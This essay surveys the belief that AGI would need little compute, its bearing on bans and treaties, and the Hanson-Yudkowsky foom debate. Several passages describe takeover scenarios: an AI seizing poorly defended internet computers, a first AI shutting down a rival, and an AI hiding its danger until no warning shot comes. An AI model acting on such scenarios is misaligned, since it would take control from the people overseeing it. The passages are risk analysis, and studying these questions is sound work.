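# The assumption that AGI would need little compute and could be built by any small team

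## The claim, and why enforcing a ban depends on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though writers set the threshold at different levels and some never state theirs. Before 2020, many writers on AI risk believed that the world already had, or soon would have, the computers needed for AGI but lacked the ideas. On that view, anyone who found the right method could build AGI on ordinary computers, so a small group might do it. Restraint, meaning a law, treaty or shared agreement not to build AGI or to build it later, has to hold for everyone who could build it, and no government can watch every small group that owns computers. The belief that AGI needed little compute thus became a reason for coordination pessimism, the view that enough of the relevant actors will not, or cannot, keep to such restraint.

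### Compute, algorithms and training

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and write FLOP/s for the number of operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A processor running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 3,000 years to perform that many operations, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips.

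*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three technical inputs to AI: compute, data and algorithms, which are the procedures that determine what the machine does with the data. Skilled people have to put all three together. Anyone can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a finished model at almost no cost, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects, which an authority can count and withhold. If knowledge is the only scarce ingredient of AGI, there is very little that someone enforcing a ban can control.

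Training is the one-off process that produces a model, and inference is running the model each time it is used. Training uses the most compute of any part of development, though the gap has narrowed. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that letting a model make repeated attempts or reason at greater length can use as much compute as a small training run. The distinction matters here because a thief who copies a method still needs enough compute to train a model, while one who copies the trained model needs only enough to run it.

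### The argument in five steps

1. AGI needs little compute, no more than a small organisation or even one person could afford.
2. A small team could find the method, or could copy it once somebody else had found it.
3. Very many actors could therefore build AGI, and they would need no facility that an inspector could see.
4. One builder is enough for catastrophe.
5. Restraint therefore fails unless everyone complies, and nobody can enforce compliance on everyone.

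The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how restraint could fail when many people can build a dangerous technology. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have such weapons, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one. In that scenario, the United States might have banned nuclear physics and closed the university departments, but the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Government employees would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Confiscating the glass and batteries would also have failed, because people would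 have hidden some.

Bostrom leaves open the possibility of control, but it would take something close to continuous surveillance of everybody. The fifth step needs the same qualification, because a state that monitored every computer might be able to enforce a ban on AGI that needs little compute. The argument assumes policing roughly like today's.

The harm a single success can do is separate from the number of people who could succeed. Bostrom compares two projects that five semi-skilled people could each complete in a year. If the product is a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that kills billions after one release, civilisation probably lasts only a few years. In the argument about AGI, AGI belongs with the pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, held in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global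 Risk* (2008) that whether a lone defector can do global damage is a fact of nature, not a human choice. If such damage is possible, a large majority of careful researchers does not help.

In 2020, a commenter on an internet forum challenged this premise. If AI improves gradually, the commenter argued, the first AGI might cost $10 billion to deploy when a hundred slightly weaker systems cost $100 million each and a million still weaker ones cost $10,000 each, and the many weaker systems would together outweigh the best one. A rogue builder would then be dangerous but not decisive, and a ban could survive some cheating. Someone replied that the AI systems might cooperate with one another, in which case the weaker ones would not offset the strongest.

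### Little compute and small teams are separate claims

The first two steps usually appear together, but they are separate claims. A team of ten with a rich backer can rent a very large cluster of chips, and an inspector who cannot find the team can still visit the cluster's owner. A method that runs on a desktop computer might take thousands of researchers many years to discover. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, shows that one input can change without the others. Its inventors had a new idea but, as Sastry and colleagues note, worked with about as much data and compute as people had before them.

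The second step has an "or" in it because an idea that is hard to find may be easy to copy. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) says that in machine learning, large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, and smaller teams follow closely, reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also doubts that the large organisations could keep their software secret from a determined and well-funded thief, and thinks the field's openness would spread much of the knowledge anyway. So even if very few teams could *discover* AGI, many could be able to build it a little later.

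The compute needed for AGI also depends on the date. The first AGI might need the largest cluster in the world, but some years later the same ability might need a small fraction of that, as methods improve and chips get cheaper. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that a brand-new algorithm would probably become much cheaper within a year, because nobody would yet have learned to run it efficiently, while a familiar one that only just worked on the biggest cluster might take a couple of years. A person can therefore deny that the first AGI will be cheap and still accept that the argument applies at a later date. A treaty meant to last for decades has to cope with the later cost, though one meant to gain five years may not have to.

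### The arithmetic of many builders

A simple model shows how the number of capable actors bears on restraint. Let *N* be the number of actors who could build AGI and *p* the chance that any one of them does so. Each refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If their choices are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance *P* that at least one builds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

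| Capable actors (*N*) | Chance that at least one builds, if *p* = 1% | Largest *p* that keeps this chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5% | about 2% |
| 100 | about 63% | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | near certainty | about 0.001% |

The right-hand column shows what "unless everyone complies" requires of each actor. With five actors, each can have a two per cent chance of breaking the agreement and it will probably hold. With ten thousand, each actor's chance must be no more than about 1 in 95,000, and no law achieves that level of compliance.

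Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the formula to people who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent wrongly proceeds about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 50%. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and in a larger group that member's estimate is likely to be further above the true value.

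The model can also cover a span of years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a two-parameter model to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once thousands or millions of people have the power to end it. A rough version for AGI treats *p* as each capable actor's yearly chance of building it. If *p* is one in a thousand, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of five actors builds AGI within twenty years, but with ten thousand actors, someone almost certainly builds it in the first year.

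### Where the number 100 came from

Bergal asked whether people should take seriously a world in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. This seemed most likely to Bergal if safety was the harder problem, if software rather than compute limited progress, if the compute available to individuals grew quickly, and if organisations leaked. Bergal's impression was that most attention at the time went to arms races among a few actors.

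In the comments below Bergal's post, one reader thought the scenario unlikely, reasoning that a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of them probably will. Things would then get much better or much worse very quickly. The reader allowed two exceptions. The first was poor secrecy combined with a large compute overhang, meaning a stock of existing hardware that a newly found algorithm could use at once. The second was a policy that succeeded in restricting AGI research for some time. This second exception is a problem for supporters of a ban, because more actors could become capable of building AGI while the ban holds.

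One commenter put the average chance that a capable actor builds *unaligned* AGI (one whose aims conflict with human interests) at about 0.01, and inferred that it would arrive when roughly 100 actors were able to build it. The commenter suggested the chance could be that low because of laws, because people are naturally averse to risk, or because research and "warning shots" (early accidents short of disaster) had made the danger common knowledge. Strictly, 100 is the average number of actors needed to reach the first builder. Under the formula, the chance that at least one actor builds it passes 50% at 69 actors.

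The objections concerned the value of *p*. One reader argued that an AGI clever enough to do serious damage would also be clever enough to expect punishment and wait, so the warning shots might never come. Another had met two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One of them thought it morally good for AGI to increase the complexity of the universe, and the other claimed to be "prepared to walk over bodies" to build it. The commenter admitted that two people were probably not a representative sample, and nobody in the exchange had better data.

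Still, the disagreement shows when the amount of compute needed matters. If *p* is one half, two capable actors give a 75% chance that somebody builds AGI, and five give 97%. Somebody would then usually build it before there were a hundred capable actors, so AGI that needs a lot of compute would be nearly as hard to restrain as AGI that needs little. If *p* is 0.01, the chance that somebody builds it depends almost entirely on the number of actors. The argument from little compute therefore matters most to people who think that most potential builders would hold back.

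### Why the actors are not independent

The formula multiplies the actors' chances together, which is valid only if their choices are independent. In practice they are far from independent, and some of the resulting errors make the formula's answer too high while others make it too low.

Shared evidence lowers the risk below the formula's figure. Suppose there is an even chance that a frightening accident persuades everyone to stop, so that *p* is zero, and an even chance that no such accident happens and *p* is 2%. The average *p* is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 actors builds AGI falls from 63% to about 43%. With 10,000 actors, the chance is 50% instead of near certainty.

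A careful actor who is about to go ahead may also ask why nobody else has, and treat their inaction as evidence against acting. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent with three equally capable peers should act only if it estimates the initiative's value to be at least one standard deviation of the estimation error above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that builds on a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, proves that following one's own impression is not an equilibrium among agents who share the same goal. Those agents are idealised, however, and someone who wants AGI for profit or glory has no reason to lower their estimate because others have held back.

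Agreements link participants' choices more directly. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Such an agreement requires participants who can identify one another, which is less likely in a larger and more scattered group.

An actor's *p* can rise when it suspects that a rival is building. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and the conversations that followed started the British project. A few laboratories or governments that watch each other closely could all start building for the same reason, even if each would have been reluctant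 to build without rivals.

Finally, using an average can understate the risk when actors are very unequal. Suppose four of five capable actors would never build AGI and the fifth is certain to try and able to succeed. The average *p* is 20%, so the formula gives a 67% chance that someone builds it, but the true figure is 100%. This case becomes more likely as *N* grows because, as Bostrom argues, a large enough population almost always contains somebody willing to do any given reckless thing. Four governments can usually identify the fifth actor and bargain with it or try to stop it, but if it is one of ten thousand small teams, they have to find it before they can do either.

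## The original case: only knowledge is missing

In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed that ten researchers spend two months at Dartmouth College working on "artificial intelligence", the first recorded use of the term. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of their listed problems, which included language, creativity and self-improvement. Progress was far slower, but half a century later McCarthy still held that decades-old computers were fast enough if people knew how to program them.

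*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) reported that the predominant view in the field was that software, not hardware, was the bottleneck. The paper gave the position of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years.

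### Timing AI by hardware or by insight

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead based their predictions of when AI would arrive on the growth of computing power. McGinnis's law-review essay *Accelerating AI* (2010) cites Moravec for a millionfold increase over thirty years, or twenty doublings at eighteen months each, and Kurzweil for the estimate that computer hardware would equal a human brain between 2025 and 2030. McGinnis thought hardware alone would not be enough and expected the software to be a daunting challenge, but he thought the two were advancing together.

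In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), Yudkowsky rejected this way of forecasting. He said that Moore's law cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive because AI is a software problem. He cared only about the threshold at which software could strongly improve itself, and he said nobody had a graph of progress towards it.

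The two camps disagreed more about dates than about who would have enough hardware. If Kurzweil was right, a machine with a brain's capacity would exist by about 2030 and get cheaper every year, so a small group could soon own one. If Yudkowsky was right, small groups might own enough hardware already. The difference still matters for efforts to restrain AI. If AI depends on better hardware, slower chip progress should delay it, and people can track how close it is. If it depends on a missing idea, someone could find that idea at any time, and governments couldn't prevent this by slowing chip production.

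Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human with less sensory data and fewer computing operations. He wrote this in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He also thought a small group of programmers could teach such a mind at first. In his view, intelligence was mostly "architecture", meaning built-in knowledge of how to learn, such as knowing to look for causes, and architecture depended mostly on deep insights.

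The list deliberately leaves out the reasons for these positions, but Yudkowsky gave one in the interview. He argued that the brain's hardware is crude. Nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and each synaptic operation gives off about a million times the theoretical minimum heat. He saw no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to the optimum.

But slow signals and wasted energy do not show how many operations a mind requires. Nobody could measure how much compute a program needed before someone knew how to write it. Yudkowsky himself said that people who didn't know where the threshold lay should consider a very wide range of dates for AI. By the same reasoning, they should have considered a very wide range of compute requirements.

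### Better hardware lowers the understanding needed

The most careful statement of the case is in the hardware section of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He thought people outside the field talked about hardware because it is easy to measure, while progress in understanding intelligence can't be plotted on a chart. He also argued that the minimum understanding builders need falls as their hardware improves, so there is no fixed minimum of hardware. Natural selection is the extreme case. It produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping chance mutations and using a colossal amount of brute computation.

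On this view, the compute AGI needs depends on how well its builders understand intelligence. A team with a deep theory could manage with a modest machine, while a team with a poor theory would need a huge one. As computers improve, worse and worse theories become good enough.

That worried Yudkowsky because more computing power doesn't help with what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it improves itself. Developers can make an AI capable by using brute force or combining techniques they barely understand, but he saw no obvious way to make it friendly by either method. He could accept people succeeding at both AI and Friendly AI, or failing at both, but faster computers made it easier to succeed only at AI. He joked about a version of Moore's law in which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

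He illustrated the problem with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical manufacture of things atom by atom. In his example, a well-meaning international consortium develops it and prevents every direct danger, including accidents with self-copying machines. But the technology also produces extremely powerful tiny computers, which spread because people evade the restrictions or because nobody imposes any. Somebody then uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force, which makes the consortium's precautions useless.

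Yudkowsky still expected the first AGI to take tremendous effort to build, because some people would make such an effort and one of them would succeed as soon as success was possible at all. He also imagined a promising prototype attracting another $100 million in investment, which would buy a thousand times as much supercomputing power. He doubted that this would make the system nearly a thousand times as intelligent, but admitted that he had no calculation to support the doubt. His closest evidence was a comparison with chimpanzees. Humans have about three times as much brain and six times as much prefrontal cortex, which he took to suggest that software matters more than hardware, but also that a small increase in hardware can support a large improvement in software. The chapter therefore allowed that a rich, well-equipped project could build AGI first.

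### Why controls on computers were expected to fail

Yudkowsky would not rely on supercomputer regulations to prevent AI, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Suppose that a law bans everyone from using the largest machines, that those machines cost a thousand times as much as a small group can spend, and that the computing power a given sum buys doubles at the pace of Moore's law. The group could afford the banned amount of computing power after ten doublings, or fifteen to twenty years. By then ordinary products would provide that much power, so an authority that wanted to keep the limit would have to police them. A fixed limit on supercomputers would therefore only delay the group, but the delay could still be useful, since fifteen years might be enough for other work.

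Yudkowsky also argued that a rule against powerful computers would leave them in the hands of people who broke it, so its supporters had to show that the benefit of having fewer such machines outweighed the danger of spreading them unevenly. He called the benefit dubious and expected the entire AI community to fight the proposal. Still, he would not have put much effort into opposing it, because he did not expect the builders of Friendly AI to need supercomputers.

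He could imagine regulations that controlled a small set of very expensive machines. But computers were everywhere, even in watches and dishwashers, whereas efforts against nuclear proliferation can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium. In his view, the world was separated from danger "only by missing knowledge", not by large visible installations such as centrifuges. He compared this to a world in which lumps of enriched uranium, each too small to explode, had powered cars and ships for years before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In such a world, anybody with a garage could build a bomb once they had the idea.

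The comparison assumes that AGI would need only a small number of computers, which is the point in dispute. Small lumps of uranium would be dangerous in that world because people could collect enough for a bomb from a few cars. Home computers would be similar only if a few of them were enough for AGI, and nobody, including Yudkowsky, knew how many it would take.

Yudkowsky took the same view eight years later, when Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world. Without magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". His best idea was a Manhattan Project on an island, where well-paid researchers could work on parts of the AGI problem without their publications bringing disaster closer. This plan restricts publication but not computers, which makes sense if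 knowledge is what is scarce.

Others repeated the contrast with nuclear weapons. In a 2012 forum discussion, a reader asked why nobody could simply ban AI research. The original poster answered that nuclear weapons require rare material and heavy equipment, which governments can track to some degree, while AI research requires only "a few computers". The poster argued that even a monitor on every computer would not be enough, since it would have to recognise dangerous AI code before anyone had written any, and that the monetary, military and political incentives to build AGI were huge.

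Another reader replied that this assumed computers were already powerful enough, and that if they were not, governments could restrict computing in general before they became so. The author was "pretty sure" that the hardware for at least one AGI existed but could not prove it, and conceded that restricting computing would delay AGI, because worse hardware requires better software. That concession follows from Yudkowsky's account, since if better computers reduce how much builders need to understand, halting hardware progress keeps that requirement from falling. The author still objected that any country that slowed its computing would fall behind the others, so the plan would need something like a world government. This objection relied on competition between states, unlike the forum's case against restricting AI research, which relied mainly on cheap computers.

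### Compute overhang

If software arrives last, the hardware for it will already be in place. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), described how this surplus of hardware, called an overhang, could build up. If computers keep improving for decades before anyone finds the algorithms for general intelligence, there will be so much cheap computing power that copies of the AI can spread across it and soon outnumber people. Yudkowsky and colleagues had described the same possibility in 2010 as a "glut of hardware" on which many AIs could run at high speed.

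The size of the overhang depends on how late the software is. Suppose a machine costing $1 million is powerful enough to run one AGI at human speed, but nobody has the software. If the software comes fifteen years later, and the price of computing has halved every eighteen months, $1 million will buy enough hardware for about a thousand copies, and a single copy will need only about $1,000 of hardware. If the software is ready as soon as the machine is, there is no overhang, and only people with $1 million can run the AGI.

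Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg pointed out this effect of delay in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). They examined the argument that AI would follow within a couple of decades once brain-equivalent hardware was cheap. A reader who doubts that argument because the software might prove much harder has reason to expect AI later, but should also expect a more abrupt change when it comes, because hardware will have kept improving in the meantime.

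A large overhang makes AI development harder to restrain because the developer can use machines that people bought for other purposes. Without it, the developer would have to build a large facility after finding the method, which would give inspectors months or years to notice. A large overhang would also let a single AI go further on its own. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, an AI that begins to improve itself would quickly improve to near the limits of its current hardware, so the more hardware it has, the further it can go before anyone has to make another chip.

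A worldwide surplus of computing hardware would not by itself let every small group build AGI, though. If one AGI needed ten thousand of the world's ten million suitable machines, the overhang would be large enough for a thousand AGIs, but only someone who could buy, rent or steal ten thousand machines could build one. The argument that anybody could build AGI therefore depends on each AGI needing few machines, however many exist worldwide.

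### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Later in his chapter, Yudkowsky sorts ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate, and then applies the scheme to technologies.

| Strategy | Who must cooperate | What it can do to a technology |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One project with enough talent, will and money | Speed up a desirable one |
| Majoritarian | Most members of a large group, such as a parliament, an electorate or the United Nations | Slow down a dangerous one |
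| Unanimous | Everyone, because a few defectors can ruin the result | Halt an undesirable one |

Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable and complained that people kept proposing them. In his view, majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades, a great deal of luck and the lifelong work of more than one person. He usually found local strategies the most plausible. He observed that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise but vastly easier to get than a global political change.

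Yudkowsky put slowing a technology and halting it in different categories. In his scheme, a majority could slow AGI and buy time, but halting it permanently would require unanimity. That requirement holds only if a single defector could cause a global catastrophe and potential defectors are too numerous and too well hidden for the majority to stop them. If a defector could not cause a catastrophe, a ban on AGI would work like a law against burglary, which is worth having even though some people break it. If potential defectors were few and visible, the majority could deal with them, as governments try to do with people seeking plutonium. He argued that potential defectors would be numerous because computers are abundant.

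He based the claim about catastrophe on the possibility of a fast local takeoff, often called "foom", in which one project's AI quickly goes from unimpressive to far above human ability. The chapter compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but the fifty-seventh layer took the pile past the point where each fission set off, on average, at least one more. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, the series dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If it leads to 1.0006, the series keeps growing until something else stops it. A tiny difference in the AI's design could therefore change the outcome enormously.

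The analogy shows that smooth progress can produce a sudden jump, but not that AI research has such a threshold. In the 2016 interview, Yudkowsky treated whether there would be an explosion or a fizzle as an open factual question that the real landscape of algorithms would settle. In his 2008 list, he also allowed for a slower takeoff and wrote that one lasting two years would still support his argument. A commenter pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

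A takeoff of this kind made restraint look hopeless, but it also offered an alternative. If the first AI to cross the threshold could destroy humanity, a Friendly AI that crossed it first might be able to prevent every later disaster. A small lead could be enough. In one of the chapter's examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, develops nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses the new tools to shut the rival down. One project could then protect everyone without anyone else's agreement. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect, and because of it he could be pessimistic about treaties and still have some hope for the outcome.

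He thought the truly hopeless case was one in which a single AI could wipe out humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI was powerful enough to stop researchers from building more. He compared this to dealing from a pack of cards, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up. He considered such a balance of powers unlikely.

Bostrom later generalised this idea in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. "By default" means in a world like the present one, with limited policing, no effective global government, and people with very varied motives, a few of whom would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. An easily made nuclear bomb would be a black ball, and so would AGI that runs on ordinary computers.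 The general argument doesn't depend on any facts about AI, so it gives no evidence on whether AGI could run on ordinary computers.

Bostrom also distinguished technologies that are dangerous because almost anyone can use them from those that are dangerous because powerful states have strong reasons to use them. Pessimists about AI restraint often gave both reasons.

### Cheap computers and military advantage are separate reasons

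McGinnis argued that a ban on AI research would not work in a world of competing states, because states could gain a military advantage from AI. Even within a state, it would be very difficult to prevent individuals from doing the research. He put more weight on the military argument, which opens his essay. Because military technology depends so heavily on computing power, he thought regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth".

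Either reason could hold without the other. If AGI required a factory-sized computer costing $100 billion, individuals could not build it, so the difficulty of policing them would no longer matter. The military reason would remain, since a state that gave up its own computer would still fear the states that kept theirs. If AGI instead ran on a home computer and gave states no military advantage, they would have no reason to cheat but would still have to find every hobbyist building it.

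The military reason does depend a little on hardware. States are more willing to give up a weapon when they can check that their rivals have too, and a factory-sized computer is easier to find than a program. If AGI needed such a computer, a treaty against it would be easier to verify, but governments still might not want one.

Yudkowsky and colleagues relied on incentives too, even though they believed AI was a software problem. In 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested that the world regulate and restrict dangerous new technologies. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's competitive advantages and the enormous benefits it could bring, such as eradicating diseases. They did not mention cheap computers at this point, and their objection would apply even if AGI were expensive.

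McGinnis also thought fears of uncontrollable machines were overblown, because people mistakenly expected an artificial mind to share human malevolence. He opposed a ban partly because he believed it would sacrifice a useful technology for little gain in safety. Yudkowsky thought AI would be fatal by default, and he opposed relying on a ban because he expected it to fail. Both were pessimistic about coordination, but they would have disagreed about how much a successful ban was worth.

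### Solving the technical problem first

All these writers recommended work on the technical problem. Yudkowsky's strategy was to ensure that the first AI was Friendly. A few researchers would have to work out how to build one, and somebody would have to get it right on the first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. The Singularity Institute made Friendly AI its main approach to reducing risk. McGinnis wanted the United States government to fund research on it, and hoped that a friendly AI would help prevent less friendly ones from emerging.

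Yudkowsky defended the choice as the safer bet under uncertainty. Just as a bridge designed for trucks can also carry cars, an AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden leap in intelligence would probably stay friendly through slow growth. If no leap came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy of trying to make most AIs friendly. But a plan designed for slow growth would fail catastrophically if the leap did come. Yudkowsky was comparing ways of making AI safe, so his argument does not show that attempts to slow AI down are worthless. More time would also help the technical work, which he thought would take years.

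He applied the same thinking to the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could help manage nanotechnology, while the computers that nanotechnology made possible would only make unfriendly AI easier to build. He preferred to ask how much people could speed up or slow down each technology, rather than whether the world should develop it at all. He doubted that the field could use a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and thought it would do more good to fund talented young scientists to work on Friendly AI full-time for several years.

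Yudkowsky's pessimism about coordination always depended on how many people could build AGI. In the 2021 preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he wrote that at least some of the leading people at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. The prospect of the technology spreading beyond them made him gloomy. He later supported an international treaty, but in 2008 he had seen the technical problem as the only one that a small group could solve without everyone else's consent.

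## The early objections: large industries and few chip factories

Yudkowsky hoped that a small group could build Friendly AI, and feared that another small group would build something worse first. The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubted that a small group could do either. The two argued about it in 2008 on a blog they shared, and again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these exchanges. The writer Gwern Branwen raised a separate objection, that advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, so governments might be able to slow hardware progress even if they could not stop people from writing software.

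### A team in a basement against an industry

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the scenario he expected with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a team much like the AGI projects of the time finds some deep insights, combines them with published ones, and works in private until its AI can reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. In a 2008 comment, he suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, though he called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it". An AI that needed more computing power could rent it or take over poorly defended computers on the internet.

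Hanson's first counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. His team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else if a few key insights were enough, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

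Hanson thought the same was true of minds, and that a mind's ability comes mostly from its content, meaning what it knows and the routines it has learned, and much less from its basic architecture. He compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because of its many people and activities. Someone could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. Hanson also cited Eurisko, a 1980s program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It soon stopped improving, and Lenat concluded that it knew too little. He then began Cyc, a vast store of hand-coded everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had been growing for years without taking off, which was some evidence against Lenat's explanation.

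Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters was again the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only about five million years ago, and their brains have almost the same areas, yet chimpanzees can't do science at all. A modest change in design therefore seemed to have produced an enormous change in ability. Hanson attributed the difference to culture. In his view, the decisive change was that language let people share innovations and build on them. If so, the human case supports the view that large groups make most of the progress.

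They also disagreed about whether AI projects would share their work. Yudkowsky observed that existing projects wrote most of their own code and took little from one another. He argued that even two copies of the same program might form different internal concepts of an apple and be unable to exchange what they had learned about it. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, because commercial developers gain from sharing parts. Secrets also spread between firms when employees change jobs, and Silicon Valley companies accept this because they learn other firms' secrets in the same way. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack but is missing thirty of theirs, its overall lead may be small.

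Yudkowsky replied that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to do what secrecy requires, citing the National Security Agency. He said the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. The audience laughed, but this is a serious difficulty for Hanson's argument. A secretive team can add its own discoveries to everything an industry publishes, so it does not have to match the industry's total effort. Yudkowsky expected the decisive event to be somebody's first working prototype, not gradual improvement by a large industry.

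Hanson allowed one exception, whole brain emulation, in which a team would scan a human brain and model it on a computer. An emulation does nothing useful until it is right, and then it works as well as a person, so the first team to succeed could gain a sudden lead. If computing was very cheap by then, the team could run many copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

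His objection did not otherwise depend on how much compute AGI needed. He said that future superintelligences would need vast computing resources, but also that many people already had fast computers in their basements. A cheap computer therefore gave no team an advantage over the others. He was disputing the claim about small teams, so someone could accept his argument about industries and still believe that AGI would run on a desktop.

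Hanson ended up giving less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Neither had a way to measure how much of intelligence depends on architecture. Hanson could cite a large literature on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements, but the technologies it covered could not redesign themselves.

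Hanson was not proposing a ban, but if AGI depends on the work of a whole industry, as he thought, a ban could succeed with the support of a majority. Closing the industry would also deprive an outlaw team of most of what it needs, including future publications it would have used for free, so a few defectors would matter much less. That support would be hard to get, because a large industry has many owners, workers and customers who would fight its closure. Whatever the industry had already published would also remain available.

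### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The argument resumed in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from human experts' games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It passed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version yet.

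Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries and got a better player. Hanson's view had implied that such accumulated content would prevent rapid gains, and that one laboratory would not get far ahead because it would need components from many other companies. But AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need them. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself.

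Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Programs sort lists far faster than anyone can, and linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected others. But most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the best evidence would be how complex a system had to be before it could do a broad range of tasks, and AlphaGo Zero provided little information about that because it only played Go.

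Go is also unusually suited to this method because both players can see the whole position, the rules are exact, and a program can play as many practice games as it has time for. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go was a closed system, but answered that people had still taken centuries to learn to play it well.

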